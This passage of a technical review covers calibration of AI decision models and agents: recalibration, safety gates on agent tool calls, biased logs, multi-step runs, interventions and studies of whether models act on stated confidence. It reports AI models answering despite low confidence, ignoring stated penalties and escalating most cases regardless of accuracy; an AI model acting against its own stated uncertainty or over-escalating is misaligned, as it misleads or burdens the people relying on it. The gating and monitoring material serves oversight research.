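b = 0.160     a = (4.595 − 0.160) / 2.197 = 2.02
```

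Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single adjustable number, T. F's probability of 0.50 has a logit of 0, so no T can change it. The best T is therefore the one that corrects the other group, 2.197 / 4.595 = 0.48.

| F's probability | Decisions that were right | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
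| 0.50 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

After any of the three corrections, a gate with a threshold of 0.95 accepts the 800 good cases, and the shop's cost falls from $5,000 to $1,800. Real data has many different scores, so a computer searches for the values that fit best. Rafe and Das tried 120 temperatures between 0.2 and 20 and kept the one that gave the reference answers the highest probability overall.

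When a group of cases with a higher score is right less often than a group with a lower score, isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both their combined frequency. For example, if 60 out of 100 cases with a score of 0.70 are right, but only 58 out of 100 with a score of 0.80, both groups get 0.59.

Recalibration can work with few labels. In Islam's test, fitting one temperature on 50 labeled messages lowered Jev's median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels, the median ECE was still 0.058, so a single temperature could not correct most of the remaining error. On the crash reports, Platt scaling or isotonic regression reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

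Temperature scaling can't correct Jev's most confident answers, because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and a probability of exactly 0 or 1 stays the same at every temperature. Jev gave 41% of the bank messages a confidence of 1.0, and 2.5% of those answers were wrong. Isotonic regression could lower the 1.0 to 0.975, but no correction of the rounded number can separate the answers that should have had 0.999 from those that should have had 0.995. If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $5,000, the threshold for skipping review is 0.999, and no group of Jev's answers in this test was reliable enough to meet it. Rafe and Das describe the same limit for crash events that happen in fewer than 1% of reports.

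A temperature that someone else fitted can also worsen calibration. Kev-9B ships with a temperature of 2.30, fitted on questions with few options. On the 150-option task, applying it raised ECE from 0.051 to 0.377. To see why, suppose a model gives its top option 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A temperature of 2.30 lowers the 0.90 to 0.72 with two options, but to 0.13 with 150, because each of the 149 small probabilities grows and together they take most of the total.

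### Why a correction can't add knowledge

AUROC depends only on which case in each pair has the higher score. A strictly increasing correction g never changes that:

```
p₁ > p₂    exactly when    g(p₁) > g(p₂)
```

Temperature scaling of a single probability is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if its slope a is positive. A strictly increasing correction keeps every pair of cases in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Resolution doesn't change either, because two cases share a score after the correction exactly when they shared one before. Isotonic regression may merge neighbouring scores, which removes some distinctions between cases but can't create any.

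The owner of a gate could therefore have accepted the same cases without the correction by adjusting the threshold. If the numbers are random, as estimator C's were, the best correction replaces them all with a single constant.

On the workflow decisions, the multilingual version of Laya, a small open-weight model, was right 35% of the time, below the 47% achievable without reading the input. Fitting a temperature still lowered its ECE from 0.279 to 0.044, but only by moving its probabilities towards an even spread over the options. Rafe and Das write that "Scaling cannot create resolution", and the lower ECE here did not mean that Laya's probabilities had become more informative.

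The first of two apparent exceptions is a score that ranks cases backwards. A decision model called Span-01 had an AUROC of 0.288 on Messoudi and Mansar's prompt injections, and reversing its scores would raise that to 0.712. Reversing them adds no information, because resolution doesn't depend on the direction of the ranking. Anyone who finds such a score should first check whether the question or the labels are the wrong way round.

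The other exception concerns lists of options. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another has 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. With a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.69 and 0.75, so the second case now ranks above the first. The order can change because the correction uses the whole list rather than just the top probability. It never changes which option comes first within a case.

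### What can add it

New information has to come from outside the score. In the earlier example of account thieves, login records removed about 60% of the uncertainty that remained after the customers' messages. A correction can also use such information. If the shop fits separate corrections for requests with and without a receipt, it turns estimator A into B, and all of the improvement comes from the receipt.

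A second model can also help. Rafe and Das give a formula for a gate that escalates its doubtful cases to another model:

```
accuracy of both together = accuracy of the first model
                            + share escalated × advantage of the second model on those cases
```

On the customer requests with 150 options, they let Jev escalate 26% of its decisions to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 94.2%, so Gemma must have been about 11 points more accurate on the escalated cases. Gemma alone also reached 94.2%, but the combination cost only 64% as much. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, found a small gain in quality as well as a lower cost. When Jev escalated its uncertain answers to Claude Haiku 4.5, the two together scored 0.639 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared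 with 0.622 for Haiku alone, at 27% of Haiku's cost.

Escalation is worthwhile only if the first model's confidence identifies cases that the second model handles better. Kev-9B escalated 56% of the same customer requests to Jev, and the combination cost 8% more than using Jev for every request and was no more accurate.

The largest gains came from training on the user's own labels. Messoudi and Mansar trained the smallest version of Kev on about 10,000 examples from their six datasets, which took 37 minutes on one graphics card. Its AUROC on unsafe agent runs rose from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.938, well above Jev's 0.768. On programming answers, its AUROC rose from 0.599 to 0.810, but its ECE worsened from 0.051 to 0.160. A developer who compared only the ECEs would have kept the original model, even though the trained model had a better Brier score (0.205 against 0.245) and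 recalibration could only have improved it further.

Rafe and Das also found that an older and much smaller kind of model, trained on each task's labels, usually beat Jev. It was right on 95.3% of the customer requests and 79.3% of the workflow decisions, compared with Jev's 91.3% and 73.2%. A firm can recalibrate a decision model with 50 labels, but if it has several thousand, it should at least compare that model with a classifier trained on them.

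### Leaving a margin for chance

Even after recalibration, a threshold that looks safe on the labelled cases can let too many errors through on new ones, because the error rate is usually higher on cases that weren't used to tune it. Messoudi and Mansar studied gates that allow an input only if its harm score is below a threshold, with limits on the share of allowed inputs that are harmful. Thresholds chosen by simple methods exceeded the limit on new data in roughly half of the settings.

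A method called Learn Then Test broke the limit in only 7.8% of settings. It works like this:

1. Before looking at the labelled cases, the developer lists candidate thresholds in a fixed order, here from the strictest to the most permissive.
2. For each threshold, the developer counts how many labelled cases the gate would allow and how many of those are harmful.
3. The developer calculates how likely such a low count would be if the true rate were at the limit. If the chance is at most 10%, the threshold passes.
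4. At the first failure, the developer stops and uses the most permissive threshold that has passed.

With a limit of 5%, a threshold needs at least 45 allowed cases to pass, even if none of them is an error, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. The method doesn't require calibrated scores, but the labelled cases have to be a random sample of the cases the gate will handle.

The extra certainty greatly reduces automation. On the customer requests, Jev's gate accepted 93% of answers with an ordinary tuned threshold, and 4.9% of those were wrong. With a stricter version of Learn Then Test, it accepted only 53%, and 0.9% of those were wrong. More labelled cases would narrow that gap, but the gate would still accept few or no answers from a model that ranks them badly.

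### When the gate hides the outcomes

Many firms would like to recalibrate on their own logs instead of paying for labels, but a gate often determines which outcomes those logs record. If the gate blocks an agent's tool call, the call never runs, and nobody learns whether it would have done harm.

Suppose a gate lets tool calls run if their probability of being harmless is at least 0.95. The developer now wants to switch to a new model and recalibrate it on the old gate's logs. The new model gives a probability of 0.90 to 200 past calls:

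| What the old gate did | Calls | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Let them run | 150 | 147 |
| Blocked them | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 167 |

The logs contain only the 150 calls that ran, and 98% of those were harmless. The correction therefore raises the new model's 0.90 to 0.98, and the new gate lets all such calls run, but only 83.5% of them are harmless. Without the correction, the gate would have blocked them all, so recalibration made a cautious gate dangerous. Collecting more logs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the blocked calls would still be missing.

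The remedy is to examine a random sample of the cases whose outcomes are hidden. Here, an employee could read one in five of the blocked calls and judge whether they were harmless, without running them. On average, the sample would include 10 of the 50 blocked calls in the table, and 4 of those would be harmless. Each sampled call stands for five, so the estimate is:

```
(147 + 5 × 4) / 200 = 83.5%
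```

With only 10 sampled calls, the estimate could easily be off by 3 or 4 percentage points, but that is far better than 98%. The sample has to be random, because if the employee reads only the blocked calls that someone has complained about, harmless calls will be overrepresented. Rafe and Das followed the same principle with the crash reports, drawing cases for human judgment with known probabilities and weighting them accordingly.

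At the refund gate, the hidden outcomes are those of the automatic payments. Employees review the escalated requests, so the shop learns which of those decisions were right, but a customer who gets an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it. The shop therefore has to check a random sample of the automatic payments. For a gate that chooses between answering and searching, the program can sometimes collect the missing outcomes itself. On a small random share of questions, it can answer both with and without searching, then compare both answers with one that a person has checked.

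## Do calibrated steps add up to a calibrated run?

Suppose a task takes ten steps and succeeds only if the agent gets all ten right. At every step the agent states a probability of 0.95 that the step is right. Over 1,000 runs, each step is right 950 times, so the probability is calibrated at every step. The number of successful runs still depends on how the errors are spread over the runs:

| Where the errors fall | Runs without an error |
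|---|---|
| Independently of each other | about 599 |
| Always in the same 50 runs | 950 |
| Never twice in the same run | 500 |

Suppose an agent runs a ten-step task 1,000 times, and each step has a calibrated 95% probability of success. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.95¹⁰, or about a 60% chance that the whole task succeeds, but this assumes the errors are independent. If they always fall in the same 50 runs, the task succeeds 95% of the time, and a gate that requires a 90% chance of success would wrongly block it based on the 60% estimate. Recalibrating the step probabilities can't prevent this, because they are already calibrated.

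Lin and colleagues prove the same point with two steps and one coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, and so does the run. If step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the run never succeeds. Multiplying the two steps' probabilities gives one quarter in both cases.

### Why multiplication fails

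There is a product that always gives the right answer, but it uses different probabilities:

```
P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right)
                     × P(step 2 right | step 1 right)
                     × ...
                     × P(step 10 right | steps 1 to 9 right)
```

If the errors always fall in the same 50 runs, the first factor is 0.95 and the others are 1, because a run that gets step 1 right never fails later. If no run has two errors, 550 runs reach step 10 without an error and 50 of them fail there, so the last factor is 500/550, or about 0.91. Using 0.95 for every factor is correct only if getting all the earlier steps right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right.

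Errors at different steps of an agent's run are usually correlated, because each step builds on earlier ones. If an agent copies the wrong order number at step 2, every later step that uses the number goes wrong too. Errors then cluster in the same runs, so multiplying the steps' success probabilities underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds.

Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how far off the simple product can be. For a given step, let p be the share of all runs in which the step is right, and q the share among runs without an earlier error. Let R be the share of runs that get that far without an error, and ρ the correlation between having a clean record and getting this step right. Then:

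```
q − p  =  ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) / R)

error of the simple product  ≤  sum of |q − p| over all steps after the first
```

In the ten-step example, if the first nine steps are independent, R is about 0.63 before the last step. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the chance of getting that step right from 0.95 to about 0.967. The effect grows as clean runs become rarer. In a typical case with 20 steps, correlations of about 0.13 push the limit above 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

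They also measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps per run. A step counted as right if it did not lengthen the plan that a built-in expert program would need to finish the task. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step frequencies gave a predicted share of error-free runs of 49% after 20 steps, but the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the predicted share was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

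Overconfidence distorts the product in the other direction, making it too high. If an agent states 0.97 for steps that are right 95% of the time, the product over ten independent steps is 0.74 instead of 0.60, so a 2-point gap per step becomes a 14-point gap for the run. In an experiment with chains of four unrelated questions, ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one set of chains with correlated errors, overconfidence distorted the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

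The product also assumes that one wrong step ruins the run, although agents can recover from errors. Counting a step as right whenever the task can still succeed after it would allow for recovery, but nobody can observe that while the agent is working, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the run's chance of success. It is simpler to estimate that chance directly during the run and compare the estimates with how the runs ended.

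### Calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). After each step, the agent states the probability that the whole run will succeed. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE of these probabilities, each compared with the final outcome of its run. Probabilities from the same run share one outcome, so error margins have to be computed by resampling whole runs rather than single probabilities.

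Pooling all the steps can hide large errors. Suppose 300 runs reach a first checkpoint. 200 of them finish soon afterwards, all successfully, and the other 100 continue to a second checkpoint, after which 40 succeed. An agent that states 0.70 at every checkpoint has a TC-ECE of 0, because 280 of the 400 statements were made in successful runs. But 80% of the runs at the first checkpoint go on to succeed, and only 40% of those at the second do, so the agent is overconfident by 30 percentage points in the runs that need help.

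In the experiments, all four models showed this kind of late overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions with up to six steps each. Its stated chance of success was 17 points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6, and its TC-ECE was 0.125. A correction fitted on all steps together lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama-3.1-8B were overconfident from the start and became more so, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 statements.

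A developer should therefore check calibration separately at early and late steps, and record whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each. Few runs reach the late steps, so those figures will be uncertain, but leaving them out would hide miscalibration there.

### A baseline that knows only the step number

Lin and colleagues tested whether stated confidence contains useful information by comparing it with a formula that uses only the number of steps taken so far. In the example with 300 runs, such a formula would return 0.80 at the first checkpoint and 0.40 at the second.

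This baseline is like the constant prediction, except that it uses a separate base rate for each step instead of one for all cases. It can be calibrated at every step, but it gives all runs at the same step the same number, so it can't show which of the 100 remaining runs will fail. Its AUROC is 0.50 at each checkpoint but 0.68 over both together, because runs still going at the later checkpoint are more likely to fail. A gate based on this formula is just a time limit, which a developer can set without a model.

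The table gives results for three of the models:

| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The baseline has an advantage in calibration because it was fitted on labelled runs, unlike the stated confidence. But fitting can't explain the difference in ranking. In ALFWorld, the step number ranked the statements far better than the agents' confidence did. On HotpotQA, the small difference in AUROC could be chance. Gemini's confidence ranked its HotpotQA runs clearly better than the step number did, but its runs were so short and similar in length that the step number ranked them no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495. Gemini was also badly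 calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248, even though it solved more questions than Qwen2.5-32B.

Llama's AUROC is well below chance. The calibration gaps imply that its stated confidence rose from about 0.6 in the early steps to more than 0.8 in the last ones, while most of the runs still going by then failed. Recalibration brought its TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by replacing nearly every stated confidence with the base rate of 0.11. The corrected Brier score was 0.098, the same as for a constant prediction of 0.11.

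The baseline must not use the run's final length, because an agent doesn't have that information in the middle of a run. On HotpotQA, adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, because runs that used up all six steps mostly failed.

### Estimators built for whole runs

If an agent's own statement is a poor guide, a separate estimator can use the record of the run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which computes 48 features from the token probabilities of every step, such as how much they vary within a step, how they change between steps and how many steps there are. A logistic regression fitted on a few hundred runs marked as successes or failures then turns the features into a probability of success.

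The table shows three of the eight sets of tasks used to test HTC: factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The middle row for each test uses only the token probabilities of the last step, corrected by temperature scaling.

| Test | Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
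| SimpleQA | Last step, corrected | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| SimpleQA | HTC | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| GPQA | Last step, corrected | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| GPQA | HTC | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| HLE | Last step, corrected | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HLE | HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The corrected last step is the fairer comparison, because it also uses labelled runs. HTC's gain over it is mainly in discrimination on SimpleQA and GPQA, but almost all in calibration on HLE. The scores of the overconfident estimators suggest that the agents solved only about one HLE task in ten, so always predicting 0.10 would also give a Brier score of about 0.09. Temperature scaling did so badly on HLE because it can't move a high confidence below 0.5. HTC is well calibrated on HLE, but it does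 little to help a gate choose which answers to accept.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several kinds of estimator under the same conditions. Five models worked on four sets of tasks that require tools and several exchanges, including customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. For the agreement-based methods, each agent repeated every task three times. The table averages AUROC over the 20 combinations of model and task set.

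| What the estimator uses | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's assessment of its finished run | one model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on which actions to take | three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between final messages | three more runs | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Another model's view of whether the runs had the same outcome | three more runs, three model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

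These means are too optimistic because they use whichever variant of each method did best in each combination. This favours token probabilities most, since the comparison included many ways of combining them across steps. The choice of variant matters a lot. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, averaging the probabilities over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, but using only the first step gave 0.228. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with averages over whole runs, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5.

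No method was reliable everywhere. On the airline tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's assessment of its own runs had an AUROC of 0.356, while comparing the outcomes of repeated runs reached 0.868. For GPT-4o-mini on the telephone tasks, self-assessment reached 0.85 and comparing outcomes only 0.342. That agent failed 89% of the tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, and agreement did not indicate success. Both examples are uncertain because one contains only 13 failures and the other only 12 successes. Calibration also varied widely, with ECEs for self-assessment from 0.050 to 0.560.

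Repeating a task is also more practical in a test than in a real shop, where each repetition might issue another refund. Self-assessment is a sensible first choice for most developers because it needs only one call, but they have to test it on their own runs. Both studies applied the estimators to finished runs, so the results don't show how early the estimators could have detected a failing run.

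### Would stepping in help?

A gate needs more than a perfect probability of failure to decide whether to interrupt a run, because the decision also depends on how much the interruption would help. Suppose a failed task costs $100 and a handover to an employee costs $5. Two runs each have an 80% chance of failing if the agent continues. In one, the agent is searching the wrong folder, and an employee would cut the chance of failure to 10%, saving $65 on average after the cost of the handover. In the other, the agent has already emailed a confidential file to the wrong customer, which an employee can't undo, so a handover would only add $5 to the cost.

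```
value of stepping in = expected loss if the agent continues − expected loss if someone steps in

wrong folder:    80 − (10 + 5)  =  +$65
email sent:      80 − (80 + 5)  =  −$5
```

A gate that receives only the 80% figure has to treat both runs the same way. The refund gate could use the probability of an error alone because a review corrected wrong decisions equally well in every case.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this value in ALFWorld by replaying runs to a chosen point and trying three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among runs with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the risk score could not separate the two groups. Calibrating a confidence score lowered its ECE from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

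They then trained the same kind of predictor on different targets, with everything else unchanged. Trained to predict failure, it led to decisions that fell short of the best option by 0.513 on average. Trained to predict the result of a handover, it fell short by only 0.094. The expert in this test was nearly ideal, but the approach also worked with GPT-5.4 taking over on 300 new tasks:

| Rule for handing over | Runs handed over | Tasks solved |
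|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Predicted results of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The gain is modest in absolute terms. With a success scored as 1, a failure as −1, and small penalties for steps and handovers, the better rule averaged only 0.03 more per task than quitting every task immediately. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting hopeless runs. On mathematics and HotpotQA questions, where the only intervention was asking the same model to check its answer, the advantage over the failure score was small.

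Stepping in can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to at most 38.5%. The effect depends on three rates:

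```
change in success rate  =  p × r − (1 − p) × d

p = share of runs that fail without intervention
r = share of those that the intervention rescues
d = share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins
```

In a trial with 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The interventions rescued about 12% of the failing runs (r) and ruined about 56% of the successful ones (d). The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, intervening would lower the success rate of any agent that fails less than 82% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before switching on automatic interventions. The trial takes little effort, but an agent that succeeds only five or six times in 50 tasks gives a rough estimate of d.

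The timing of a warning also matters, because one that comes only when the agent starts to look lost may be accurate but too late. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. At that step, both agents gave their action an average confidence above 0.84. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, measured by the length of the remaining plan. Yet at most one in ten of the runs with an error succeeded, because recovering used up too many of the 50 steps.

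### Probabilities passed between agents

When several agents share a task, they use each other's probabilities as evidence. Lin and colleagues warn that agreement between agents can be misleading, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and once agents have exchanged messages, their answers are no longer independent. As with the steps of a run, calibrating each agent separately doesn't show how their errors are related.

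Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, asked whether agents should send each other probabilities or only the action they favour. They start with an artificial problem in which two agents, Alice and Bob, take turns. Three hidden values are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is:

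```
0.5 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃
```

Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1. The formula gives 0.45, so action 0 is the better choice. If the agents send probabilities, Alice begins with 0.70, since she knows only the first term. Bob infers b₁ from this number, adds the second term and replies 0.55. Alice then infers b₂ and arrives at 0.45.

If they send only actions, Alice proposes action 1. Bob's probability is 0.55, so he proposes action 1 too. If b₂ had been +1, his probability would have been 0.85 and he would have proposed the same action, so Alice learns nothing from his reply and stays with the wrong action. This happens in a quarter of all cases, however long they talk.

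Probabilities help only if the receiver can rely on them. Suppose Bob is swayed by Alice's 0.70 and replies 0.75 instead of 0.55. Alice knows that an unbiased Bob would have said either 0.55 or 0.85. She picks the nearer number, 0.85, concludes that b₂ is +1 and ends up at 0.95. Bob's bias has made her more confident in the wrong action than she was at the start.

Shi and colleagues therefore require calibration among all cases with the same pair of messages, the sender's and the one it answers. To achieve this, they fit a correction that takes both messages as input. In their example, the correction can recover Bob's original probability if his bias follows a fixed rule and different probabilities remain different after he distorts them. The correction needs Alice's message because the size of Bob's error depends on what she said.

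They tested the idea on mazes of 36 squares, with each agent seeing half of the map. Small models trained for the task solved more mazes with each of four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. Deliberately biasing the probabilities made performance fall sharply, and the correction restored nearly all of it.

The general-purpose models' probabilities were biased from the start. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging actions, and for GPT-4.1-mini it worked only slightly better. A correction fitted on 100 mazes at least doubled each model's success rate after four rounds. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses instead, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole map.

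Part of the correction's benefit came from the base rate. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any message favouring up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. This rule did about as well as the fitted correction for GPT-5.4-nano but slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds, so GPT-5's messages probably contained some information about the particular maze.

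## Do agents act on the probabilities they state?

When a model chooses its own next step and no code checks its stated probability, it may give a 60% chance that a refund is right and pay it anyway. Experiments published since November 2025 have compared models' choices with their stated probabilities, and most found large gaps.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models exam questions and put the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, and "ABSTAIN" earned 0. The penalty ranged up to 100 points. Each model also had to state its confidence. With confidence p and penalty λ, the best policy is:

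```
expected score of answering  =  p − (1 − p) × λ
answer if p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

penalty 1:    threshold 0.50
penalty 10:   threshold 0.91
penalty 100:  threshold 0.99
```

The models' confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as it should, because a penalty doesn't make a question harder. But their choices hardly changed either, and they answered most questions even when their confidence was far below the threshold.

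The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which makes them comparable across penalties.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Choices that fit the best policy | Score from its own choices | Score if code applied the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
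| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Of these four models, Qwen3-Next made the choices that best fit its confidence, but it had the worst score. Its confidence was often high enough that the policy was to answer, and most of those answers were wrong.

The prompt may partly explain this, because the models were asked for their best answer. But when they were told in a second version to abstain if they weren't confident enough, their choices barely changed.

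### Giving the model the odds and the costs

A model that answers too often might be misjudging its chances or weighing the consequences oddly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated these explanations by putting the odds in the prompt. Eight models predicted outcomes such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included a simple rule and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, each model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

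At first, the prompt included no information about costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. This switching point was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. It was above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so on the fitted line these models escalate more than half of their cases at any accuracy.

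Under the refund gate's cost formula, a 53% threshold is right if a wrong action costs about twice as much as a review, and a 91% threshold is right if it costs about 11 times as much. Neither threshold is a mistake when nobody has stated the costs. But a firm that replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini considerably changes its tolerance for errors without changing any setting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when the probability that it is right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model's choice followed this rule.

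| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Costs stated and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

So models can take stated costs into account, at least if they reason first. This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose reasoning models ignored the penalty. One likely reason for the difference is that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set a much easier task. They gave models the accuracy in the prompt and asked whether to escalate as a separate question, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to judge their own accuracy and decide whether to answer, all in one reply.

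### Evidence that only looks informative

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) changed the evidence instead of the costs. Aggarwal asked twelve models whether a stock would be worth more in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. They could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment, whatever its probability.

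| What the prompt showed besides the question | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% |
| Two recent prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel raised commitment by 48 percentage points, but the average distance between the stated probability and 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

These panels contained genuine data, but Aggarwal also tested false data in a separate experiment with 24 events. A full panel increased commitment about as much when its numbers were false as when they were genuine. The models committed in 24.5% of cases with a short panel, 37.6% with a full genuine one, and 36.8% with a full panel on which every number was false. The false numbers came from other dates and were consistent with each other, so the models could not tell they were false.

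The models behind this average differed widely. Three Claude models account for most of the effect, committing in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Of the other models, three nearly always committed and four never did, although one of those four mostly gave unreadable replies.

These commitments may also not have been very serious. The prompt did not penalize answering, and even a probability of 52% counted as a commitment. If we count only answers at least 15 points from 50%, commitment with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the increase therefore came from forecasts close to 50%, which a client might reasonably read as "nobody knows".

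Better evidence of a gap comes from runs in which Aggarwal told the models to classify the question before acting. With the full panel, they called the outcome unpredictable 90% of the time and almost never committed after saying so. This instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. The models could recognize an unpredictable question but usually didn't act on that judgment unless the prompt made them state it first.

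### Were the probabilities calibrated?

The paper's title suggests that the models' probabilities were good enough and only their actions were at fault. The 257 commitments made with the full panel don't support that. Aggarwal splits their Brier score as follows:

```
Brier score  =  miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty
             =  0.0391 − 0.0081 + 0.2500
             =  0.281
```

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. The stated probabilities resolved only 3% of the uncertainty, and their miscalibration was nearly five times that amount, so they were neither calibrated nor informative. The title is accurate only if "know" means recognizing that the question is unpredictable, which is a different task from forecasting the price.

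The price tended to rise less often when the models gave a higher probability that it would. It rose 35% of the time when they gave a probability between 55% and 65%, and 67% of the time when they gave one between 35% and 45%. The AUROC was 0.346, below the chance level of 0.5.

The published decomposition of the Brier score understates this pattern. Aggarwal calculated it with isotonic regression, which assigns almost no resolution to probabilities that rank cases backwards. Under Murphy's definition, which ignores direction, those two groups alone contribute about 0.017 to resolution. Since the Brier score is fixed, miscalibration must then be at least 0.048.

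The backwards ranking is probably an accident. If it were real, anyone could predict these supposedly unpredictable prices by reversing the models' forecasts. The 257 forecasts also cover at most 40 events, and the models agreed with each other 90% of the time, so there were far fewer than 257 independent forecasts. The safest conclusion is that the probabilities were no better than a constant 50%.

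### Bets, searches and diagnoses

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven older models to forecast questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. They then gave each model $100 and the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

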